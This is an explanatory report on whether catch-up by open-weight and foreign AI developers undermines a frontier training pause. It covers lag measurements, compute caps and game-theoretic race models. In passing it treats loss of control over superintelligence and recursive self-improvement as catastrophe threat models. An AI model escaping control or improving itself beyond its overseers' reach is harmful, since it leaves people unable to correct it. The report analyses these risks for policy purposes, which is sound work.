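# Catch-up by open-weight and rival developers as an obstacle to a frontier AI pause

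## Why a pause by leading developers would narrow their lead

A frontier pause is a halt to training or improving AI models beyond the most capable level already reached. Its advocates want time for safety research, security and law to catch up with what the models can do. The most common practical objection is that some developers would not stop. A company or country behind the leaders could keep training, reach the level at which they halted, and perhaps pass it. The leaders would then have given up their position, and others would have built the more capable models anyway. Leading developers give this as a reason not to stop, or at least not to stop alone.

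"Leader" and "follower" here refer only to capability. The leaders in late 2026 are three American companies that run closed models on their own computers, where customers can use but not copy them. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared recent releases on economically valuable tasks and ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first in a field that included Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The nearest follower that publishes its models is Moonshot AI, a Beijing company. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculated that on 3 December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Other developers that publish models include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, all of which appear in Lambert's lecture *Open Language Models* (2026).

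### Compute, weights and methods

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Meta's Llama 3.1, from July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, which gives

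$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A compute cap limits, by law or agreement, the computation used to train one model or the computing power a developer may use for research. A cap of $10^{26}$ FLOP per model would permit a repeat of the Llama run but forbid one three times as large. Regulators like to base limits on compute because they can count it, whereas capability is hard to define in advance.

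An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download, run and modify. For example, Moonshot showed Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and set 4 November as the date for publishing its weights, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Open source, as Lambert defines it, also includes the training data and code. For a pause, the weights are what matters, because anyone who has them has the model's capabilities without training a model.

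Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a developer reach the same capability with less training compute. For example, Moonshot changed how a model's layers use the outputs of earlier layers, and found that the altered model matched a standard one while using 20 percent less training compute. With such a saving, a developer under a fixed cap on training compute can build a better model than before, one that would previously have required 25 percent more compute than the cap allows.

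Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek used its R1 model to produce several hundred thousand worked answers, then trained smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. A developer can distill its own models, as DeepSeek did, or a competitor's, though the competitor usually objects. Anthropic called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations" while denying that it had ever wanted a ban on open weights (Willison, 2026).

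Raschka's 93 days is a lag, the time between a leader reaching some level and a follower reaching it. This differs from catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to reach the level at which a leader stopped. The lag comes from a period when leaders kept advancing and followers could learn from them, so it is only a rough guide to catch-up time if leaders paused.

### The argument, premise by premise

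Set out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. The leading developers stop training models more capable than their best existing ones.
2. Followers, whose models are still below that level or below a cap, go on training.
3. The followers' methods and data improve, so each unit of training compute buys more capability.
4. The gap therefore shrinks, and closes if the pause lasts long enough.
5. The leaders foresee this before they decide.
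6. The leaders would rather keep their lead than have the pause, so they decline to stop.

The argument assumes that leading developers halt. Whether followers' methods will improve, and do so fast enough to close the gap before a pause ends, are empirical questions that measurements of lags and training efficiency can help answer. Followers can also catch up during a plain halt by buying more chips, so better methods are strictly necessary only when a cap holds followers to less compute than the leaders have already used.

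If the leaders paused, a follower might stop training too, either because it feared the same risks or because it had been racing only because the leaders were. But Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, found no sign in July that Beijing wanted to slow. Followers may also depend on the leaders' models. *America First*, a newsletter piece by mtslive, gives what it calls a simplified picture, in which American laboratories advance the frontier while Chinese ones distill their outputs and release open-weight versions soon afterwards. To the extent that this is right, a halt by the leaders would also slow the followers, and the gap would close later than the lag suggests.

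The earlier premises do not show that a developer that foresees losing its lead would refuse to pause. That depends on how much it values the lead compared with the pause. A company that thought its next model had a serious chance of causing a catastrophe could accept every factual premise and stop anyway, while for one that thought the risk was small, even a modest threat from a follower would be reason enough to continue. One can therefore resist the argument either by denying that the gap would close in the time available, or by accepting that it would and denying that this is a good enough reason to continue.

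### A halt, a cap and pacing

How fast the gap closes depends on what the leaders give up. Suppose a follower is $L$ months behind, measured in months of progress at the leaders' normal speed. Let $v$ be the follower's speed and $r$ the leaders' speed during the period of restraint, where 1 is the normal pace. After $t$ months the gap is

$$L - (v - r)\,t,$$

and the follower draws level after $L/(v-r)$ months, provided $v$ is greater than $r$.

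With a full halt, $r$ is zero, and a follower three months behind and moving at the normal pace catches up in three months. Under pacing, where the leaders continue frontier development below full speed, the same follower needs six months if they go at half speed and thirty months if they go at nine-tenths of full speed. These figures assume that the follower's speed stays the same when the leaders slow, which is the assumption most open to doubt. If the follower slows as much as the leaders do, the gap never closes.

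The formula fits a cap on training runs less well, because a cap limits the size of a run but not the speed of research. If the cap equals the size of the leaders' largest run so far, followers with fewer chips can keep adding more until they can do a run that large. The leaders then have no advantage in training compute, but they may still have better methods and data, and they can use their larger stock of chips to run more experiments. A cap that also covered research computing would remove part of this remaining advantage. The gap therefore tends to shrink towards the difference in know-how, and closes completely only if that know-how spreads or followers develop it themselves.

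The prospect of a narrower lead discourages leading developers from pausing, but it may encourage their rivals to join. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* argues that a modest slowdown, delaying releases by a few more weeks, could hurt the top Chinese firms less than it would hurt a leading American laboratory, particularly if the agreement leaves room to catch up. That would make the Chinese firms more likely to sign. A rule that preserved the leaders' margin exactly would be easier for American laboratories to accept, but Chinese firms would have less reason to agree to it.

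### Three kinds of follower

A domestic rival threatens a leader's revenue. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI and Google did not, customers who wanted the best model could move to a rival within months, and so could investors and staff. Domestic rivals are also the followers that a domestic law can bind most easily. A statute that applied the same cap to every American developer would remove their fear of losing ground to one another, though not to anyone abroad. No such statute exists yet. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but these laws do not limit training. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws wrote that the race among laboratories had made the question of protecting the public "even more urgent".

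Open-weight developers threaten control over who has the capability. The operator of a closed model can watch for misuse, refuse a customer or withdraw the model. Nobody can do that once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, and users can remove the safeguards. Hajdari reports a contrary argument from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, that openness makes models safer because outsiders can audit them and find the weak points. Open-weight developers are also a commercial threat. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing stock market listings at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative.

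A domestic law could forbid companies to publish weights above some level of capability, but it could not recall the copies already in circulation or stop foreign companies from publishing their own. American officials considered acting against open weights in the summer of 2026. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), they "debated a ban and declined it".

A foreign state's AI industry threatens national power, meaning the military, economic and diplomatic weight that a country expects to draw from having the best AI. Because this fear is about gains relative to a rival, a country could refuse a pause that would make it safer if its rival would gain more. American law can restrict sales of advanced chips and access to American models, but it cannot bind a Chinese laboratory, so anything further needs Beijing's agreement. The chip restrictions have the most effect. Astral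 Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of "fast follow", in which the country works to close a large deficit in chip production and expects to do best at applying AI in industry. Hajdari notes that Chinese models must already pass government safety and content reviews before release, so Beijing has the legal means to restrain its own companies if it chooses to.

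A single company can fit more than one of these categories. Moonshot competes for the leaders' customers, publishes its weights and belongs to the industry of a rival state, so it threatens an American laboratory in all three ways. American officials have treated it as a threat too, and when Kimi K3 came out they accused the company of building on stolen US intellectual property. CEPA, a policy institute, describes the accusation as an attempt to recast a technical achievement as theft. A compute cap passed by the US Congress would bind Amazon, which makes the open-weight model Ergo, but not Moonshot. This is close to the outcome that opponents of a domestic pause most fear.

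### From a six-month pause to pacing

The argument took its present form in the spring of 2023. On 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to "include all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not quickly agree on one. The letter gave no limit in FLOP, but *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested a threshold on training compute as one way to define the limit. Although the pause was meant to cover all laboratories,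 those with systems weaker than GPT-4 would still have been free to train up to its level.

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed the proposed six-month pause in April 2023 because it would "simply benefit China" (Prakash 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The Future of Life Institute had already argued that nobody "wins" by building a system that may be uncontrollable, and that six months is "not long enough for others to 'catch-up.'" The second point was right about open-weight developers at the time. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, found that they did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model than GPT-4, until July 2024. But the argument holds only if the pause is short and the lead is long. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* later described a "surgical pause", which would be timed for just before AI becomes dangerous and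 kept short so that China and others would not have the chance to catch up. No leading laboratory paused in response to the letter.

Both conditions have since weakened. The Center for AI Safety reported that in autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered over 50,000 signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. A ban with no end date could give followers enough time to catch up. A lag of 93 days is also about half of the six months that the institute had once thought too short for catching up. By the summer of 2026 the leading developers were also talking about slowing down, which they now called pacing. Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. More than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked the US government to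 help build the tools for a slowdown, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* gave a game-theoretic reason: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat.

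## What game theory says about a leader's choice to stop

Axios compared the leading laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Whether the comparison is right depends on how much a leader would gain by continuing while everyone else stopped. Fairly small changes in that gain can turn the situation into a different game.

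### Risk avoided and lead lost

Start with a single leader that takes its followers' behaviour as given. Let $p_c$ be the probability of a catastrophe if the leader continues and $p_s$ the probability if it stops. Let $V$ be the value to the leader of a future in which there is no catastrophe and it still has its lead, and let $K$ be the part of that value it loses if others catch up. A catastrophe counts as zero. Continuing is then worth $(1-p_c)V$ and stopping is worth $(1-p_s)(V-K)$, so the leader does better to stop if

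$$(p_c - p_s)\,V > (1-p_s)\,K.$$

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if the leader continues. If the leader and its followers all stop, the risk might fall to 5 percent, and the leader should accept a loss of up to about 16 percent of $V$. If only the leader stops, the followers can still cause the catastrophe, so the risk might fall only to 17 percent, and the leader should accept a loss of no more than about 4 percent of $V$. Stopping alone also gives up more of the lead. For both reasons, a leader can sincerely favour a joint pause and still refuse to stop first.

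### Two games that differ in one payoff

To include the followers' choices, we can measure every outcome relative to the one in which everyone races, which we set to zero. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Leader's payoff | Others pause | Others race |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | +1 | −2 |
| Leader continues | 2 in the first game, 0.5 in the second | 0 |

In the first game, if the others pause, the leader gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. If they race, it gets 0 by continuing and −2 by pausing. Continuing is better either way, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the others have the same payoffs, everyone races and gets 0, although a joint pause would have given each of them 1. Trust doesn't help, because the leader would continue even if it were certain that its rivals would stop. A penalty larger than 1 would help, and so would monitoring. If the others detect a secret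 advance in time with probability $d$ and go back to racing, the expected payoff from cheating is $2(1-d)$, which is less than 1 when $d$ is above one half.

In the second game, continuing while others pause is worth only 0.5. The leader now prefers to pause if the others do and to race if they race. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It has two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other. If the leader thinks the others will pause with probability $q$, pausing is the better bet when

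$$q - 2(1-q) > 0.5\,q,$$

or when $q$ is above 80 percent. That is a lot of confidence to place in a rival, and the reason is the −2. If a leader could notice a failed pause quickly and resume, so that pausing alone cost only 0.5, the required confidence would drop to 50 percent. A pledge that binds only once others have joined attacks the same term.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, worked through a version of the first game for two countries. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it advances while the other pauses, and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. With those payoffs, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating worse than complying, on average. The deterrence is weak, though, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 percent of the time at that detection rate.

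A frontrunner and a laggard can face different incentives. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled one of each, both choosing whether to race or pause in the development of superintelligence. Depending on the parameters, both pause, both race, or both would pause if they trusted each other. In a fourth case, which they call "Subversion", the frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Opponents of a pause describe this same situation, but in the model the frontrunner chooses to pause knowing that the laggard will race.

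### When the follower gains more

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, international relations scholars argued about how far a concern for relative gains, meaning gains compared with a rival's, keeps states from cooperating. Liberal institutionalists thought that states care mainly about their own gains and that institutions can help them cooperate. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that they had misunderstood both realism and how anarchy, the absence of any authority above states, makes states less willing to cooperate. Realists think states also care about who gains more, because a partner may later become an enemy.

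One can write this concern as a weight $k$ on the difference between the rival's gain $h$ and one's own gain $g$:

$$U = g - k\,(h-g).$$

Suppose a joint pause is worth +1 to the leader and +2.5 to a follower, which gets the same safety and also narrows the gap under a cap. If the leader puts weight $k$ on the difference between its payoff and the follower's, it values the deal at $1 - 1.5k$ and rejects it when $k$ is above two thirds. A smaller weight is enough to turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. In a symmetric version where a joint pause is worth +1 to each player, a leader that continues while the follower pauses gets 0.5 and the follower gets −2. The leader prefers this outcome to the joint pause once $k$ passes 0.2.

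That example is unfavourable because whoever pauses alone loses so much. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agreed that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, but found that they matter much less when the original game is not already a prisoner's dilemma, and less still when there are more than two competitors. A state that gains slightly less than one partner may still gain relative to everyone outside the deal. Frontier AI looks close to the two-actor case at the national level, but the concern should be weaker among the three leading American laboratories.

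*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) attributes the disagreement to the constraints states face rather than to their preferences. States in Powell's model want only absolute gains, but they worry about a rival's relative gain when the rival could later use it against them, for instance because the losses from fighting have become small enough to make war worthwhile. By this reasoning, a leader should reject a deal that benefits both sides if the expected later loss exceeds the immediate gain. If a pause is worth +1 now, and the leader sees an 80 percent chance that a stronger follower will later take 1.5 from it, the expected loss is 1.2 and the leader should refuse.

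### A promise the follower cannot make binding

The follower could promise not to take the 1.5, but it would have to keep that promise after the balance of power had changed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, identified this commitment problem as one of two main reasons why rational states fight when a bargain would leave both better off. The other is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. A rising state cannot commit itself to making modest demands later, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it is still ahead.

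A pause can create the same problem without any war. Suppose a future without catastrophe is worth 100, and two countries divide it according to their relative strength. If they race, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise the leader gets 70 and the follower gets 30, so their expected payoffs are 56 and 24. Suppose a pause removes the risk but lets the follower catch up. Both would do better than racing if they agreed to pause and give the leader 65 and the follower 35. But once the follower has caught up, it can demand 50, and nothing in the agreement stops it. The leader foresees this and races, because 56 is more than 50. The follower then expects 24 instead of 35 because it could not credibly promise to accept 35.

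The consequences could be worse than a refused pause. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It finds a significant risk that a rival would attack pre-emptively rather than live under the winner's terms.

Agreements can avoid the problem if they leave the leader able to respond to violations. In Gan's game, the leader can restart development when it finds a violation, and the payoffs make restarting better than waiting, so it does not have to rely on the follower's word. This works only while the follower needs longer to catch up than the leader needs to notice and react. Another approach gives the follower a continuing reason to comply. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a self-enforcing pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries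 in return. Nuclear agreements are the precedent for this exchange. When the rewards of preeminence are high, such a pact prevents a race only if the gap between leader and follower is of intermediate size.

### Whether a narrower gap makes a race more dangerous

So far the gap has mattered because the leader wants to keep it. It may also affect how carefully both sides behave, though the formal models give conflicting results on this.

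*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the standard argument that close races are dangerous. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its project succeeds, $1-e$ if another team's project succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where $e$ measures enmity between teams.

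If every team knows the others' capabilities, the result follows in a few lines. Let $\Delta$ be the leader's margin in capability over the second team. To win, the second team must cut its safety to just below $s-\Delta$, where $s$ is the leader's level, and its expected payoff is then about $s-\Delta$. If it lets the leader win, it expects $s(1-e)$. The leader can be as safe as it likes until these are equal, which happens at

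$$s = \Delta/e,$$

or at full safety if that ratio exceeds 1. With maximal enmity, a margin of 0.5 gives a 50 percent chance of disaster and a margin of 0.1 gives 90 percent. The leader cuts corners because someone is close behind, so in this model catch-up makes the race more dangerous. The model has no option to pause, and it makes the first success decisive.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the trade-off between safety and performance but let luck affect who wins. If $k_i$ is a state's performance after it has paid for safety, its chance of winning is

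$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}},$$

where $e$ is now the mathematical constant and $m$ is the decisiveness of the race. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when $m$ is 2 and 88 percent when $m$ is 20. When both states know the gap, a narrow one is again the dangerous one, because a little less safety might decide the outcome. As luck becomes more important, cutting corners buys less and both states become more careful.

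When each state knows only its own strength, weaker states take more risk, so the risk a state takes depends on how far behind it believes it is. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the American missile programme. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge of capabilities would have helped in that case, and in the model it also reduces risk unless the race is highly decisive. Published benchmark comparisons may therefore reduce risk when competitors are far apart but increase it when the race is very close and decisive.

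Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reached a more conditional answer in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). In their model, two states learn about a technology over time and can deploy it at full power, deploy a weaker version they understand better, or wait. Each state loses 1 in a disaster, $e$ if its rival wins the race, and nothing if it wins, where $e$ measures enmity and is less than 1. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is too weak to win with, the laggard waits, and the risk of disaster rises when it catches up. If enmity is high and the laggard already has something effective, it gambles on deploying early because that gives it the best chance of winning. Catching up then lowers the risk, since the laggard can reach the same performance more safely.

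These results differ mainly because Armstrong and colleagues let only the highest-scoring project cause a disaster, whereas in *Safety Not Guaranteed* a project that is behind can cause one. The second assumption seems more realistic for frontier AI, at least if models somewhat below the frontier are already dangerous. It also has some behavioural support. In the laboratory game reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. A stylised game is weak evidence about how governments behave, but the finding counts against assuming that a comfortable lead makes everyone careful.

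*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making the most powerful version of a technology somewhat safer can increase the total risk, because states that had held back now deploy it. Larger safety improvements reduce the risk. This complicates the case for a pause to do safety research, since a pause that ended after partial progress could leave rivals more willing to deploy and only slightly better protected.

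Recent models let the players slow down and respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, the firms only race. If it is high, racing regardless of what the other firm does is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is. In between, both are possible. For example, suppose a firm's own progress raises its profits at rate 2, its rival's progress lowers them at rate 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. Both racing and pacing are then possible at effective hazard rates from 0.5 to 1.

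In the pacing equilibrium, the firms reach a safe pace through catch-up. The leader slows or stops while the follower races to draw level, and then both advance only as fast as safety does. Whether the leader allows this depends on how it expects both firms to behave after they draw level. In one example with a hazard rate of 0.9, a leader whose rival will keep racing gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing until the rival catches up and 0.3448 from racing at once. That 1.5 percent difference is enough to make the leader race. If both firms would pace after drawing level, the leader slows. The prospect of catch-up alone therefore does not determine the leader's choice, even when it cares only about profit. The leader will not wait if safety is too far behind. At intermediate risk, a long delay before firms reveal their internal models also makes pacing unsustainable, because a cheater can build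 a large lead before anyone responds.

Between countries, parity looks less helpful. Roussel and colleagues find that racing by both sides dominates when capabilities are nearly equal, because that is when a sprint is most likely to change who wins. Gan finds that deterring a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring one with weaker research of its own, because the first could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. So a narrower gap might draw a follower into an agreement, but it also leaves the leader less time to enforce it.

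### What winning would be worth

In all these models, finishing first has value, and one can challenge the leader's reasoning on that point. If nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the country that builds it first suffers the same catastrophe as everyone else instead of gaining control over the world.

Roussel and colleagues make this explicit by letting the cost of an uncontrolled system, $C$, exceed the value of a safe victory, which they set at 1. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. A state that was certain to win by racing would then expect

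$$0.85 - 0.15\,C.$$

If losing control is as bad as winning is good, that comes to 0.70. If it is three times as bad the figure is 0.40, and above 5.7 times it is negative, so that the state would be better off if nobody built the system. In the earlier table, this is what could push the payoff from continuing alone down from 2 to 0.5, or lower. (Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban.)

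Racing may raise the 15 percent as well. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a simple model in which a developer is safe as long as its capabilities stay within the range its safety research can handle. A developer near the edge of that range has to be able to hold back, and competitive pressure makes this harder. Racing also leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability. A lead can give a developer room to be careful, as the wide margin does in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it improves safety only if the leader is willing to let the gap narrow.

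A lead might also be worth less than governments suppose, even if control is easy. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon argues that human-level AI will not remove mutual vulnerability to nuclear weapons, so even a country with an enormous economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. That weakens the commitment problem, because a follower could do less with its new position. But Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that stability depends on what decision-makers believe, right or wrong. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

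### Payoffs that nobody has measured

Without measured payoffs, these models can show which beliefs would justify stopping, but not whether a real leader should stop. Gan says that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and the conclusions are sensitive to them. In the baseline, survival apart from control is worth 1 and control is worth 4. If control is instead worth 1.5 and nothing else changes, the same formulas give payoffs of 1.375 for a joint pause, 1.2 for advancing alone, 0.25 for mutual racing and 0.6 for pausing alone. Pausing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so the two countries are no longer in a prisoner's dilemma and have no conflict.

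The current race doesn't show whether developers are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, because mutual racing is a stable outcome in both. A leader's choice after learning that its rivals had stopped would be informative, but no frontier developer has yet been in that position. Public statements are also poor evidence, since a company that wants rivals to slow down has reason to say it would join them, and one that wants to avoid regulation has reason to exaggerate the threat from abroad. How long a lead would last is easier to measure than what a leader would do if its rivals stopped.

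## How far behind followers are

In measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models were roughly two to ten months behind the best closed ones. A six-month pause would outlast the shorter lags but not the longer ones. The estimates vary partly because the lag differs by skill and partly because of how evaluators convert test scores into months.

### From scores to months

Raschka measured how far each open-weight model lagged behind closed models at release, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. The lag is the number of days between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the open-weight model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September 2026, and Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, so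 the lag was 64 days.

By 3 December the lag was 93 days, although neither model had changed, because a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a follower releases something better. The lag also depends on which release date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) says Moonshot began selling access to the model on 23 October, which would make the lag 52 days. The November date is the right one for someone worried about misuse of downloadable weights. The October date is a better guide to what Moonshot can build, though the company must have finished training the model even earlier.

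Leaders also advance in jumps. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that each laboratory releases models only every few weeks to several months, so their progress does not appear as a smooth curve. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on an index run by the research institute Epoch AI, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Its lag could be measured as eight months from GPT-5 or five months from Gemini 3 Pro. Raschka's rule measures from the first closed model to match or exceed the follower's score, which gives the shorter lag.

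### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch estimates a capability $C$ for each AI model, along with a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$ for each benchmark, such that the expected score is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. Because Epoch fits all the benchmarks together, it can compare models tested on different ones.

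Epoch AI found that from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model lagged the best model in the world by an average of four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and measured the lag from the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, it resampled the benchmark scores and refitted the index many times, and it counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples.

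The 5 percent rule favors followers, because a model that scores lower in 94 percent of the samples still counts as level. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher, the average lag rose to six months. Both versions average the lag over every day in the period, including the waits between open-weight releases, so they should give a longer lag than measuring only on release days.

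Epoch's scores also change as it adds results. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gave them 169 and 166. Shifts of two or three points matter when the whole gap is about 8, though less so if most models' scores move together.

Chinese developers have usually been further behind than open-weight developers as a group. Epoch AI found that since 2023 Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Open-weight developers as a group were probably closer because Meta, an American company, published some of the best open-weight models early in that period. Chinese open-weight models have since overtaken American ones. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind the frontier when its weights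 came out on 1 December, so the best American open-weight model is now about three months behind the best Chinese one.

### Two models under several tests

The disagreement between evaluators is easiest to see when they test the same model. Several tested DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 (June 2026).

*How far behind is open-source AI?* used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a different index from Raschka's, and matched V4 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GLM-5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own set of benchmarks and put V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It later found GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

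Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results on 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or reverse-engineering a program, with five attempts at each. It also reports results on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One range has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

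| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, in *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks, AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| 32-step cyber range, AISI | more than 7 months | just under 7 months |
| Overall capability, CAISI | 8 months | about 6 months |

For both models, the index of mostly familiar benchmarks gives the shortest lag. The long cyber attack test and the government's general evaluation give lags about two to four times as long. AISI treats its cyber range results as weaker evidence than its narrow task results because it has fewer ranges, and it could not tell whether a model that stalled lacked hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

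### Public tests, private tests and real work

One reason for the pattern is that developers train with public benchmarks in mind. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks, whose questions are not available to developers, and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. Epoch knows of similar evidence, and thinks it plausible that open-weight developers tune their models to public benchmarks more aggressively than closed ones do. If so, public benchmarks understate the lag by about four months.

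Results on realistic work are harder to convert into months, but they are mostly consistent with the longer estimates. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as building data tools and drafting short research reports. Mantell and Stewart report that closed models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even on those. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months in September on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

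Even broad indices can rank the models differently. Willison reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. On the scale Raschka used, it was level with Fable 5.1. Rankings also differ by subject. Lee found that Astra led Fable 5.1 in mathematics but trailed it in software engineering. A follower could therefore be close behind in one field and much further behind in another, so the success of a pause meant to contain one dangerous skill depends on the lag in that skill.

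Some comparisons report the gap in scores but not the lag in time. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a gap of 2.7 percent between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Such a gap can shrink without any catching up, because there is little room to show a lead near the top of a benchmark. For example, if $\alpha(C-D)$ in Epoch's formula is 0 for one model and 1 for another, they score 50 and 73 percent. If both values rise by 3, the models score 95 and 98 percent on the same test. The difference has fallen from 23 points to 3, although the follower is as far behind in capability as before.

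### Models that nobody outside can test

Public comparisons also miss the leaders' best models. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, and Epoch says that leading closed developers hold some models back for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders, so a comparison restricted to publicly available models would exclude it.

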